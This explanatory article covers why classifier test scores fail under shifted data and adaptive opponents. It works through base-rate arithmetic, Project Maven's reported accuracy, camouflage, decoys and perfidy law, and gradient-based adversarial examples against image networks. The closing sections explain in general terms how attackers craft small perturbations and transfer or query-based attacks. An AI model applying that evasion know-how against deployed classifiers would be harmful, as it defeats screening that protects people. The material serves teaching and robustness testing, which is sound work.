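# Testing classifiers against deception: why benchmark scores fall when an opponent adapts

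## What does a classifier's test score promise?

A classifier sorts cases into classes. It can be a computer program, a customs officer with a checklist or a trained dog. Many classifiers are now machine-learning programs, which engineers fit to a large collection of labelled examples and then score on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled test cases used to compare programs. Buyers tend to read the score, usually a percentage, as a forecast of how well the classifier will perform in use. This is reasonable for many jobs, but not when somebody gains from the classifier's errors and can change what it sees, as is normal in war, the moderation of online speech and most of security.

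In a discrimination task, a person or system decides which of two or more classes an object, message or person belongs to, and errors have serious consequences. ("Discrimination" here has its older meaning of telling things apart.) For example, someone has to decide whether a vehicle on a drone's camera is a military truck or a farmer's pickup. On a platform that forbids recruiting for terrorist groups, a moderation system either publishes a user's post or holds it back. At an airport, an officer either opens a scanned bag or lets it onto the plane.

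### Two errors and a threshold

A miss, or false negative, is a hostile or forbidden case that the classifier passes as harmless, such as a bomb in a bag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless case that the classifier flags, such as a hair dryer. The harm these errors do varies enormously between tasks. An unnecessary bag search takes a few minutes, but a drone crew that mistakes a farmer's pickup for a military truck may kill the farmer. A plain accuracy figure, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, gives both errors equal weight.

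A classifier usually reaches its yes-or-no answer by computing a score for each case, which is higher the more the case resembles the hostile examples in its training data. Its operators pick a threshold, and any case that scores above it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more hostile cases but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. If the scores of hostile and harmless cases overlap at all, no threshold can eliminate both missed hostile cases and false alarms.

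The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a classifier performs at every threshold. It plots the hit rate (the share of hostile cases caught) against the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases flagged). Random guessing gives a diagonal line on which the two rates are equal, and a good classifier's curve bows away from that line towards the corner with many hits and few false alarms. Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly drawn hostile case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It is useful for ranking classifiers but less useful for running one, since an airport, for example, has to operate at a single point on the curve.

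The right cutoff depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the classifier should flag any case whose probability of being hostile exceeds 1 in 1,001. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is one half.

### What an alarm is worth

An ROC curve doesn't show the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are hostile. The base rate can matter more than the quality of the classifier.

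Suppose a classifier catches 95% of hostile cases and clears 95% of harmless ones, and 1 case in 1,000 is hostile. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are hostile, of which the classifier catches 95 and misses 5. The other 99,900 are harmless, and it flags 5% of them, which is 4,995. Operators therefore face 5,090 alarms, and 95 of those are right. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, comes to 1.9%. In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *p*:

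precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table below keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Hostile cases in 100,000 | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Many benchmarks have base rates near the top row's, because a test set with realistic proportions would have to be huge to contain enough hostile cases. In real screening, the base rate tends to be the bottom row's or well below it. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, since it is 95% in every row. In the last row, a classifier that never raises an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%. To make half the alarms right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to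 just under 0.1%, roughly a fiftyfold improvement, without losing any hits.

The classifier can still be useful. An alarm raises the probability that a bag is hostile from 0.1% to 1.9%, and only about 1 in 19,000 of the bags it clears is hostile. That may be perfectly good for choosing which bags to open, but it would be terrible for choosing which vehicles to bomb.

### The same-source assumption

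This arithmetic assumes that both 95% figures are correct. They normally come from a held-out test, in which engineers keep some labelled cases out of training and score the classifier on them afterwards. Statistical theory gives a fairly precise margin of error for such a score. If the classifier catches 950 of 1,000 hostile test cases, its true hit rate very probably lies within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. If it catches 9,500 of 10,000, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points.

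The "true hit rate" is the rate on future cases from the same source as the test cases, with the same cameras, the same kinds of vehicle and the same mixture of easy and hard cases. Statisticians call such cases independent draws from one distribution. Every held-out score relies on the assumption that future cases will come from that source, but provides no evidence for it. That evidence has to come from knowledge of where the classifier will be used, which can be lacking. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the US Department of Defense lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its own algorithms will be, and does not appear to be developing them.

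A distribution shift is any difference between the test cases and the cases a classifier handles in use. Some shifts are ordinary changes in the world, such as different weather or a new camera supplier. Others are caused by a strategic opponent, someone who gains from the classifier's errors and chooses behaviour with the classifier in mind. The two kinds can look identical in the data, since both appear as a falling score, but they call for different remedies.

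### When the world differs by accident

A classifier's accuracy can fall steeply even when no opponent is trying to deceive it, as happened in a 2021 US Air Force test. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news report from December of that year. An experimental target recogniser did well under ideal conditions, when its data came from a sensor looking for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its confidence was 90%.

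No one in this test was trying to deceive the recogniser, whether by hiding missiles or building fake ones. Simpson blamed the failure on training with the wrong data. He described a change from one sensor feed to another, so the retellings that sometimes call it a failure in "real conditions" overstate it. He also did not say how many images were used or how the errors split between misses and false alarms, so the 25% figure is best treated as anecdotal.

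Engineers use examples to adjust a classifier's confidence scores, so that it is right in about nine out of ten cases it marks 90%. This adjustment also depends on new cases coming from the same source as the examples. When the source changes, the confidence scores can become wrong along with the answers, and operators who rely on low confidence to flag likely errors may get no warning.

In principle, more varied training data can prevent accidents of this kind. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in the same news report, attributes this brittleness to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are harder to get, so some military researchers generate synthetic ones.

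Project Maven has a longer but patchy record of the same problem. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it has since grown into a system that merges radar, satellite and other data and helps commanders choose targets. In its first field trial, according to UAS Vision, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days. After just over a week and a handful of updates, which partly corrected for ordinary shift, it was correct about 80% of the time.

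Other accounts of the early years are less favorable. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong even after it had begun to help special operators in Somalia. This need not contradict the more favorable account, because a program can correctly name most of the objects in view (a high hit rate) even when most of its detections are false (low precision). Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early algorithms judged each video frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off, and that they picked up everything. The analysts soon stopped using them.

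Something similar happened in early 2022, when American officers used Maven on the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the models weren't suited to the country, snow or tanks. The team collected more satellite imagery, pressed its contractors to retrain the models overnight, and began to find things.

Bloomberg published the most widely quoted Maven figures in 2024. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary that April, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives nearly the same numbers but applies them to objects in general, with a rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. In both versions, bad weather lowers Maven's accuracy by more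 than the gap between Maven and soldiers, and a single average of 60% would have concealed that drop.

Those numbers describe software that is now at least two years old, so they can't be taken as Maven's present accuracy. Comparable newer numbers are hard to find, and Livingstone was still using the 2024 set in March 2026. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image-recognition work, lists model accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance among the objectives Maven has advanced. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reports that Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022, but that count doesn't measure accuracy, because it doesn't show how many of the targets were real or how many others the software missed.

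These percentages also measure performance only on the task that was tested. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, and describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside were killed. The survivor said they were on their way home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven was correct that there was a vehicle, and a vehicle-detection benchmark would count that as a success. Judging whether the vehicle was hostile is a separate task, and a score for detecting vehicles does not show how well a system can do it.

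### When somebody chooses the difference

Snow covers tanks and tractors alike, but soldiers put camouflage nets over tanks to hide them from people and machines. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are still camouflaged, but that it works for large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. This is one manufacturer's estimate, with no public test data behind it, but it describes a shift that an opponent caused deliberately.

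Suppose smugglers have twenty ways of packing a forbidden item, all equally common in the test set, and a scanner always catches nineteen of them and never catches the twentieth. Its hit rate on the benchmark is correctly reported as 95%. If the smugglers find out which packing works and all switch to it, the hit rate falls to zero, even though the same scanner would still score 95% on the same test set. That score is an average over the smugglers' old packing habits, which they had no reason to keep once they knew what got through.

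Real opponents face limits that these smugglers do not. They may never learn where the gap is, or the method that works may be expensive or spoil the item. Someone posting on a platform can easily find the gap by trial and error, because a rejected post wastes only a few seconds and twenty attempts would be enough. At an airport, the first failure may end in arrest. Some opponents instead try to cause false alarms, as an army does with decoys. For some image classifiers, the gap lies so close to ordinary inputs that an attacker needs only an alteration too small for a person to notice.

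More data from the same source doesn't solve this problem. If the airport scans another 100,000 bags from before the smugglers switched, it will only measure the old 95% hit rate more precisely. Data from after the switch is better, and retraining on it may well close the gap. Retraining for snow works because next winter's snow will look much like this winter's, whatever the classifier does. But once the scanner catches the twentieth packing, the smugglers have a reason to look for a twenty-first. The cases the classifier will meet now depend partly on the classifier itself, so no collection of past cases, however large, can represent them.

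To test a classifier against an opponent who adapts, a person or program has to take the opponent's side and search for cases that this particular classifier gets wrong. The search follows a stated threat model, which specifies what the opponent wants, knows and can do, and what resources are available. The result is the success rate of an opponent with that knowledge and those resources. If the classifier changes or the opponent gets more time, someone has to run the search again.

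## How do camouflage, decoys and perfidy cause different errors?

An opponent who sets out to fool a classifier can choose which error to cause. A tank crew wants enemy drones to overlook its tank, and would also like them to waste a missile on a plywood tank two fields away. The crew causes the first error, a miss, by making the real tank harder to see, and the second, a false alarm, by making the plywood one easier to see.

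Military writers have long sorted deceptions in this way. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) advises planners to decide what to hide and, perhaps, what to show in its place. They can hide something by masking it, repackaging it as something else or dazzling the observer, and show something false by mimicking, inventing or decoying. The deception researcher Barton Whaley listed the same six methods, and EUvsDisinfo, a project that tracks disinformation, has applied his list to propaganda.

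An opponent can also exploit the defender's rules and habits. It can imitate something the defender is required to leave alone, or cause so many false alerts that the defender stops reacting to them.

| What the opponent does | Error it causes | Example in war | Counterpart outside war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the real | Misses | A net over a tank | Drugs inside a shipment of coffee |
| Shows the false | False alarms | An inflatable missile launcher | Mass reporting of innocent posts |
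| Imitates a protected or trusted class | Misses, because the defender leaves that class alone | A bomb in an ambulance | A forged staff pass |
| Repeats false alerts | False alarms at first, then misses | Frequent exercises near a border | Setting off a burglar alarm night after night |

### Hiding the real

Camouflage lowers the hit rate, but a benchmark may not show the drop, because camouflage can also fool the people who label the images. If a net hides a tank from the person labelling the photograph, the benchmark records an empty field and counts a classifier that misses the tank as correct. Suppose the photographs contain 100 tanks, and camouflage hides 40 of them from both the labellers and the classifier. If the classifier finds 57 of the other 60, its measured hit rate is 95%, but its true hit rate is 57%. Testers can avoid this error by recording where the tanks were, which is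 easy on a training ground but hard with an enemy's tanks.

Misses are also harder to notice in use than false alarms. A crew that attacks a plywood tank may see the splinters afterwards, but it may not learn about a tank it overlooked until that tank opens fire. Operators who adjust a classifier from their own experience will therefore know about a larger share of its false alarms than of its misses, and may set the threshold too high.

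A person can hide from software without hiding from people. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* includes a picture of someone in a patterned T-shirt whom an image-recognition program no longer marks as a person, although the reader can see them plainly.

### Showing the false

Decoys can greatly lower a classifier's precision without changing the share of real targets it detects. Suppose an army has 20 real vehicles in an area and places 80 decoys among them. The enemy's classifier flags 95% of the real vehicles, which is 19, and 60% of the decoys, which is 48. Only 19 of its 67 alarms are correct, a precision of 28%. If the enemy fires one missile at each of 20 randomly chosen alarms, about 14 will go to decoys and 6 to real vehicles.

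Suppose the engineers had instead tested the same classifier on 20 real vehicles and 80 ordinary farm and delivery trucks, and it flagged 5% of the trucks. It would raise 23 alarms, 19 of them right, for a precision of 83%. The threshold, the hit rate and the base rate of one in five are unchanged. Precision differs because someone built the decoys to look hostile. A test set without decoys contains no information about the 60% figure, so correcting the result for a different base rate wouldn't reveal the problem either.

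The army also decides how many decoys to build. If it built 200, precision would fall to 14%. Even with the original 80, the classifier could flag no more than 19 decoys (24%) while still catching 19 real vehicles if at least half its alarms were to be right. Its operators could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but if the decoys are good, the classifier would then miss many of the real vehicles too. Decoys can therefore cause misses as well as false alarms.

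### Wearing the defender down

Attackers can also use false alarms to prepare for a later break-in. Suppose that in a typical year foxes set off a depot's fence alarm ten times and a break-in sets it off once, so 1 alarm in 11 is real. If thieves shake the fence another 90 times without breaking in, only 1 alarm in 101 is real. Guards who used to run to every alarm may then reasonably ignore the weak ones or turn down the sensor. Either response raises the defender's threshold, and the real break-in may fall below it. The thieves don't need to know how the sensor works. Testing the sensor alone won't reveal their method, because it works by changing how the guards respond.

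Armies can get a similar effect from exercises and postponed attacks. Soviet troops exercised near the Czechoslovak border for most of the summer of 1968 before they invaded. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a report for the CIA, treats these exercises as a way to prepare an invasion without openly committing to one. The exercises may also have made troop movements near the border look routine. Before the Allied landing in Sicily in 1943, the British threatened false invasions elsewhere in the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone them. Later German testimony suggests that commanders were unsure where and when to expect the attack.

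### Confusion and false certainty

Daniel and colleagues define deception as the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain a competitive advantage. The deceiver wants to change what the target believes, then what the target does, and so benefit. The researchers argue that success should be judged by the benefit, but a benchmark normally measures only the first step, whether the classifier gave the wrong answer.

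Deception can take two forms. Ambiguity-increasing, or A-type, deception makes several possibilities plausible, so the target waits for more information or spreads its forces thinly. Misleading, or M-type, deception makes one wrong possibility so convincing that the target concentrates on it.

Plan Bodyguard, the Allied deception plan that supported the Normandy invasion of 1944, included many A-type deceptions. The Allies staged threats to Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. The German deception before the attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 was M-type. Germany made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", in Whaley's words, by passing off its build-up on the border as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain and exploiting his belief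 that an ultimatum would come before any attack.

Many deceptions fall between these extremes, and one meant to mislead may only confuse if the target puts off a decision. Daniel and colleagues estimate that Fortitude South, the Allied effort to present the Normandy landings as a prelude to a larger invasion at the Pas de Calais, was about three-quarters of the way towards pure misdirection. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after D-Day, but the Germans had also placed troops from Belgium to Cherbourg in case they were wrong. The deception caused both a false alarm, because the Germans prepared for an invasion that wasn't coming, and a miss, because they mistook the main invasion for a diversion.

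A classifier's confidence score is more useful when a deception leaves the classifier uncertain than when it produces high confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose a program assigns probabilities to three possible landing sites, and its operators send the case to an analyst whenever no site gets more than 80%. An A-type deception might lead to probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, so the analyst would get the case. An M-type deception might lead to 97% for the wrong site and 3% for the other two together. The program would then report the wrong site without the case going to the analyst, even if the operators raised the cutoff to 95%.

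When a well-calibrated classifier gives a score of 97%, it is still wrong in about 3 of every 100 ordinary cases. An opponent using misleading (M-type) deception tries to make it wrong in every case.

Confidence scores prevent some hasty mistakes, but they don't completely solve the problem of ambiguity, because an opponent may only need the defender to act late. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a US Army manual that lists delayed decisions, operational paralysis and dispersed forces among the intended effects of ambiguity-increasing deception. If an opponent can create 500 uncertain cases a day and analysts can review only 100, sending them every uncertain case will delay decisions.

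Suspecting everything isn't a good substitute. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten intelligence "windfalls", valuable secrets that seemed to have reached an adversary by luck. Five were genuine and five were plants. The recipients accepted all the plants and dismissed four of the genuine windfalls as too good to be true, so they judged only one of the ten correctly. Ten cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show how suspicion can cause errors too.

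### Perfidy and permitted ruses

Most of these deceptions are lawful in war. The main legal limit is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977), which forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that belief.

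The treaty gives four examples of perfidy:

- pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce, or to surrender
- pretending to be wounded or sick
- pretending to be a civilian
- pretending to have protected status by using the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state.

Permitted ruses include camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The ICRC's glossary lists misuse of the red cross, red crescent or red crystal emblem as an example of perfidy.

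A gun disguised as a haystack can cause a miss because the enemy fails to recognise it as a target. A gun hidden in an ambulance can also cause a miss, but in this case the enemy holds fire to obey the law. If the gunners then open fire from the ambulance, they are using the enemy's respect for the law to kill.

The legal definition of perfidy is narrower than the everyday sense of treachery. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* gives four conditions under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The law of war must grant the protection, the deception must invite the enemy to rely on it, the deceiver must intend to betray that reliance, and the enemy must be killed or injured as a result. The ICRC would also include capture, but the United States would not. Destroying property is not enough, so soldiers who reach an unguarded bridge in a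 fake ambulance and blow it up have not committed perfidy, though they have broken the protocol's separate ban on improper use of the red cross emblem.

People can disagree about whether a real event meets these conditions. On September 2, 2025, US forces killed 11 people on a boat that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The Associated Press reported that the attacking plane was painted to look civilian and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. An analysis in Just Security points out that the Pentagon's law of war manual lists feigning civilian status and then attacking as an example of perfidy. *Perfidious planes?* (2026) disputes the allegation. It argues that the newspapers misread the law and that sources in The New York Times's own earlier reporting contradict the allegation. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) rejects the claim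 that there was an armed conflict. If that is right, the law of war, including the rule on perfidy, doesn't govern the strike.

Lawyers also disagree about whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. Price (2020) argues that perfidy requires human confidence. White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026), in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, prefer a functional test, under which a system has in effect relied on a signal if it classifies an object as protected and holds back an otherwise lawful attack. The functional test seems to fit the rule's purpose better, since soldiers who learn that false ambulances keep getting past their drones will stop trusting real ones too.

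### What abuse does to an honest signal

According to *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, the ban on perfidy is meant to stop malicious claims of protection from eroding the law of war. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* describes one such abuse, an ambulance bomb in Diyala, Iraq, in January 2011.

A protective emblem becomes less reliable as more hostile vehicles copy it. Suppose 1,000 vehicles carry the emblem honestly and one hostile vehicle copies it. The chance that a marked vehicle is hostile is 1 in 1,001, or 0.1%. If 50 hostile vehicles copy it, the chance rises to 50 in 1,050, or 4.8%, which makes the honest vehicles almost 48 times as suspect even though their drivers have done nothing differently.

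Most of the harm from any response falls on genuine medical vehicles. If soldiers stop and search every marked vehicle, they delay 20 genuine ones for each abuser they catch, and if they fire on every marked vehicle, they destroy genuine ones in the same ratio. An army with its own ambulances has some reason to keep the emblem trustworthy, but an armed group without any has much less.

### Should a classifier ignore the emblem?

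An engineer might argue that a classifier should ignore protective emblems and instead use features that are harder to fake, such as the heat of a tank's engine or the weight of its armour. Anyone with paint can copy a red cross, so an opponent could use one to evade a classifier that gives weight to the emblem.

An emblem can be informative even when some people abuse it. Suppose there are 1,000 unmarked vehicles in addition to the 1,050 marked ones, and 300 of the unmarked vehicles are hostile. The chance of being hostile is 4.8% for a marked vehicle and 30% for an unmarked one. A classifier that ignored the emblem and had no other evidence would give every vehicle a 17% chance, which greatly overstates the danger from the ambulances. The emblem would stop being informative only if abuse became so common that marked vehicles were as likely to be hostile as unmarked ones.

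The law is a stronger objection. Additional Protocol I requires both sides to respect and protect medical units and vehicles at all times. A civilian medical unit loses this protection only if someone uses it outside its humanitarian function to harm the enemy, and generally only after a warning has been ignored. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools and houses. If one side illegally uses civilians as shields, the other must still take precautions to protect them.

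The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the duty, so it's debatable whether the duty applies when a classifier gives a vehicle a 60% chance of being hostile. It clearly applies at 4.8%, and a commander can't remove it by deciding that a missed bomb would be more than 20 times as bad as a destroyed ambulance. The absence of an emblem doesn't prove much either, since, as Price notes, civilians don't need to wear a symbol to be protected from attack.

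A red cross doesn't prove that a vehicle is harmless. A targeting system can estimate that a marked vehicle has a 4.8% chance of being hostile, hold fire, and flag it for closer inspection. The law restricts what the attacker may do with that estimate, but doesn't require anyone to believe that every emblem is used honestly.

A better remedy is to make the signal harder to copy, as the protocol does for medical aircraft. One side can notify the other of how many aircraft it will fly, their flight plans and how to identify them. Over territory the other side controls, protection depends on that side's prior agreement, and it can order an aircraft to land for inspection. An impostor can easily paint on a red cross, but would have trouble matching an agreed flight plan and passing an inspection. However, these arrangements take longer than painting a cross and need some cooperation between enemies.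 They can also fail real medical crews who have no time to get an agreement. Where the front lines meet, such crews fly at their own risk, although the enemy must respect their aircraft once it recognises them as medical.

Civilian institutions can often check a signal more easily. A forged staff pass works much like a false red cross, since the guard sees the visitor clearly but lets them in because staff are allowed to enter. The employer can make forgery harder by issuing electronic passes that a scanner checks against a central list. But the opponent can steal a real pass instead, and the guard then has to decide whether the person carrying it is its owner.

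Mass false reporting is harder to fix in this way because the people making the reports may have genuine accounts. They flag an innocent post as abusive in the hope that the platform will remove it. Unlike an army using decoys, they don't have to build a false target, because they target someone else's real post. False reports can also make the platform trust honest ones less. If users file 1,000 accurate reports a day and a campaign adds 4,000 false ones, only one report in five is accurate. If the platform responds by giving every report less weight, it will remove fewer innocent posts, but people reporting real abuse will wait longer for help.

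## Why can a tiny change to the input defeat an accurate classifier?

A plywood tank can fool both people and programs, but machine-learning classifiers also have a weakness that people largely don't share. An attacker can change an image so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet a classifier that is right about nearly all ordinary images will misclassify it. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. A high benchmark score gives no protection against such images because it measures errors on ordinary ones.

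### Average error and worst-case error

A benchmark score estimates a classifier's average error. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, express this as an expected loss:

average error = E[ *L*(*x*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is its correct label. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E, the expectation, is the average over all cases that the source of the test set could produce. With the simplest loss, this average is the error rate.

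A second quantity, which Ilyas and colleagues credit to Aleksander Madry's group, lets an opponent alter each input before the classifier receives it:

worst-case error = E[ max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) ], where *δ* can be any change in Δ(*x*)

The change is *δ*, and the permitted set Δ(*x*) contains every change the opponent may make to the input *x*. "Max" means the largest loss that any permitted change produces. In much of the research, Δ(*x*) contains every change that alters each pixel value by no more than some small limit. With the simple loss, robust accuracy is 1 minus the worst-case error.

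Worst-case error is calculated by taking the maximum over permitted changes for each image and then averaging, so the opponent can choose a different change for each image. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 unchanged images wrong, and for each of another 600, some permitted change makes it err. Its average error is 5% and its worst-case error is 65%. The worst-case error can't be lower than the average error, since the opponent may leave an image unchanged, but a low average error doesn't limit how high the worst-case error can be.

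Testers can't try every permitted change to an image, so they search for one that fools the classifier and count the image as safe if they find none. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a better search might find errors the first one missed.

### A thousand small changes

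The simplest case is a classifier that adds up evidence. Suppose a program tells military trucks from farm trucks using 1,000 features of an image. Each feature averages 0.01 for military trucks and −0.01 for farm trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across images. Someone who judged by a single feature would be right 54% of the time. The program multiplies each feature by a weight of 0.1, adds up the results, and calls the truck military if the total is above zero.

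Military trucks then score 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0 on average. If the features vary independently, most of the variation cancels out, and the total score has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Zero is more than three standard deviations below the average, so the program is right 99.9% of the time.

An opponent who lowers every feature by 0.01 lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, which is also 1.0. The average military truck now scores zero, and the program misses half of the military trucks. If the opponent lowers every feature by 0.02, the program misses more than 99.9% of them. (If some weights were negative, the opponent would raise those features instead.) Even the larger change is a fifth of a feature's ordinary variation, so nobody would notice it by looking at one feature at a time.

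Now suppose a tester also changes every feature by 0.01, but tosses a coin to decide whether each goes up or down. The ups and downs mostly cancel, so the score typically moves by 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.03, and the program is still right 99.9% of the time. A military truck's score of 0.5 would fall below zero in fewer than 1 in 10⁵⁴ such tests, although an opponent could bring it down to zero with half the permitted change.

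The effect of a chosen change grows in proportion to the number of features, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of that number. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so for a similar classifier of such photographs, a chosen change would have about 388 times the effect of a random one. A test with random noise therefore measures how accurate a classifier is on images from a grainy camera, but gives almost no information about its accuracy against an opponent.

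### How attackers find the change

In the truck example, the attacker can see from the signs of the weights which way to push each feature. Many image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of weighted sums with nonlinear steps in between, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. An attacker who has a copy of the network can still calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. Engineers use nearly the same calculation to train the network, except that they adjust the weights instead of the image.

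Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade trained classifiers in 2013. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make accurate image networks give confident wrong answers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found in 2015 that an attacker often needs only one step, which moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Madry and colleagues (2018) popularised a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping each pixel's total change within the limit.

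*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) tests both attacks on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The table shows the network's accuracy on 10,000 test images. The limit is the most that any pixel may change, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Limit per pixel | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
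| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

At a limit of 0.15, a tester who tried only the one-step attack would have reported nearly twice the accuracy measured under the 20-step attack. Both columns show results for the same network and the same permitted changes, and only the quality of the search differs.

Changes of 0.15 are large enough for a person to see. These digits are nearly black and white, so small changes have little effect on them. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, much smaller changes can defeat a classifier. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

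Hummel and colleagues also tested a spam filter with 98.75% accuracy. They tried misspellings, extra spaces and a harmless closing phrase, but none of their examples got a spam message through. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the kind of data. However, their two experiments also differed in method. They searched for the worst change to each digit, but wrote the changes to the messages in advance, without using the filter to choose them, so the spam experiment is closer to the coin-toss test than to an attack.

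Attackers often don't have a copy of the target, but adversarial examples they make using a similar network of their own often fool the target too. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks trained for the same task learn similar features. To test the idea, they trained five network designs on adversarial examples made with another network. The designs that learned the most from those examples were also fooled most often by the other network's adversarial examples.

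An attacker can also work using only the target's outputs. If the system returns a score, the attacker can change one feature at a time and measure how the score changes. This would take about 1,000 queries for the truck program and 150,000 for the colour photograph, but changing many features at once can reduce the number of queries. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) developed an attack that needs only the system's final decision.

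### Why do such changes exist?

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed near-linearity, arguing that over short distances a neural network behaves much like the truck program, so many tiny effects add up. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), their main evidence was the success of the one-step attack. The digit experiment partly supports this explanation. If the network were exactly linear, 20 steps would do little more than one. At a limit of 0.02 the two attacks are almost equal, though neither does much damage. At 0.15 the extra steps lower accuracy by another 28 percentage points, so by then the network is clearly not behaving linearly.

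Another difficulty, according to *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), is that linear classifiers aren't always vulnerable to tiny changes. Suppose the truck example instead had a single feature that averaged 1 for military trucks and −1 for farm trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.32. A classifier using only this feature would be just as accurate as the original one, and a change of 0.01 would barely affect it. Linearity is dangerous when a classifier depends on many weak features, so a full explanation also has to cover why networks depend on them.

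Ilyas and colleagues argue that weak features help networks classify correctly. With the label *y* written as +1 or −1, they call a feature *f* useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, which means the feature tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust, or fragile, if the opponent's permitted changes can bring that average down to zero or below. Each feature in the original truck example is useful, with an average of 0.01, but it is also fragile because a change of 0.01 is enough to cancel it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even if it is fragile.

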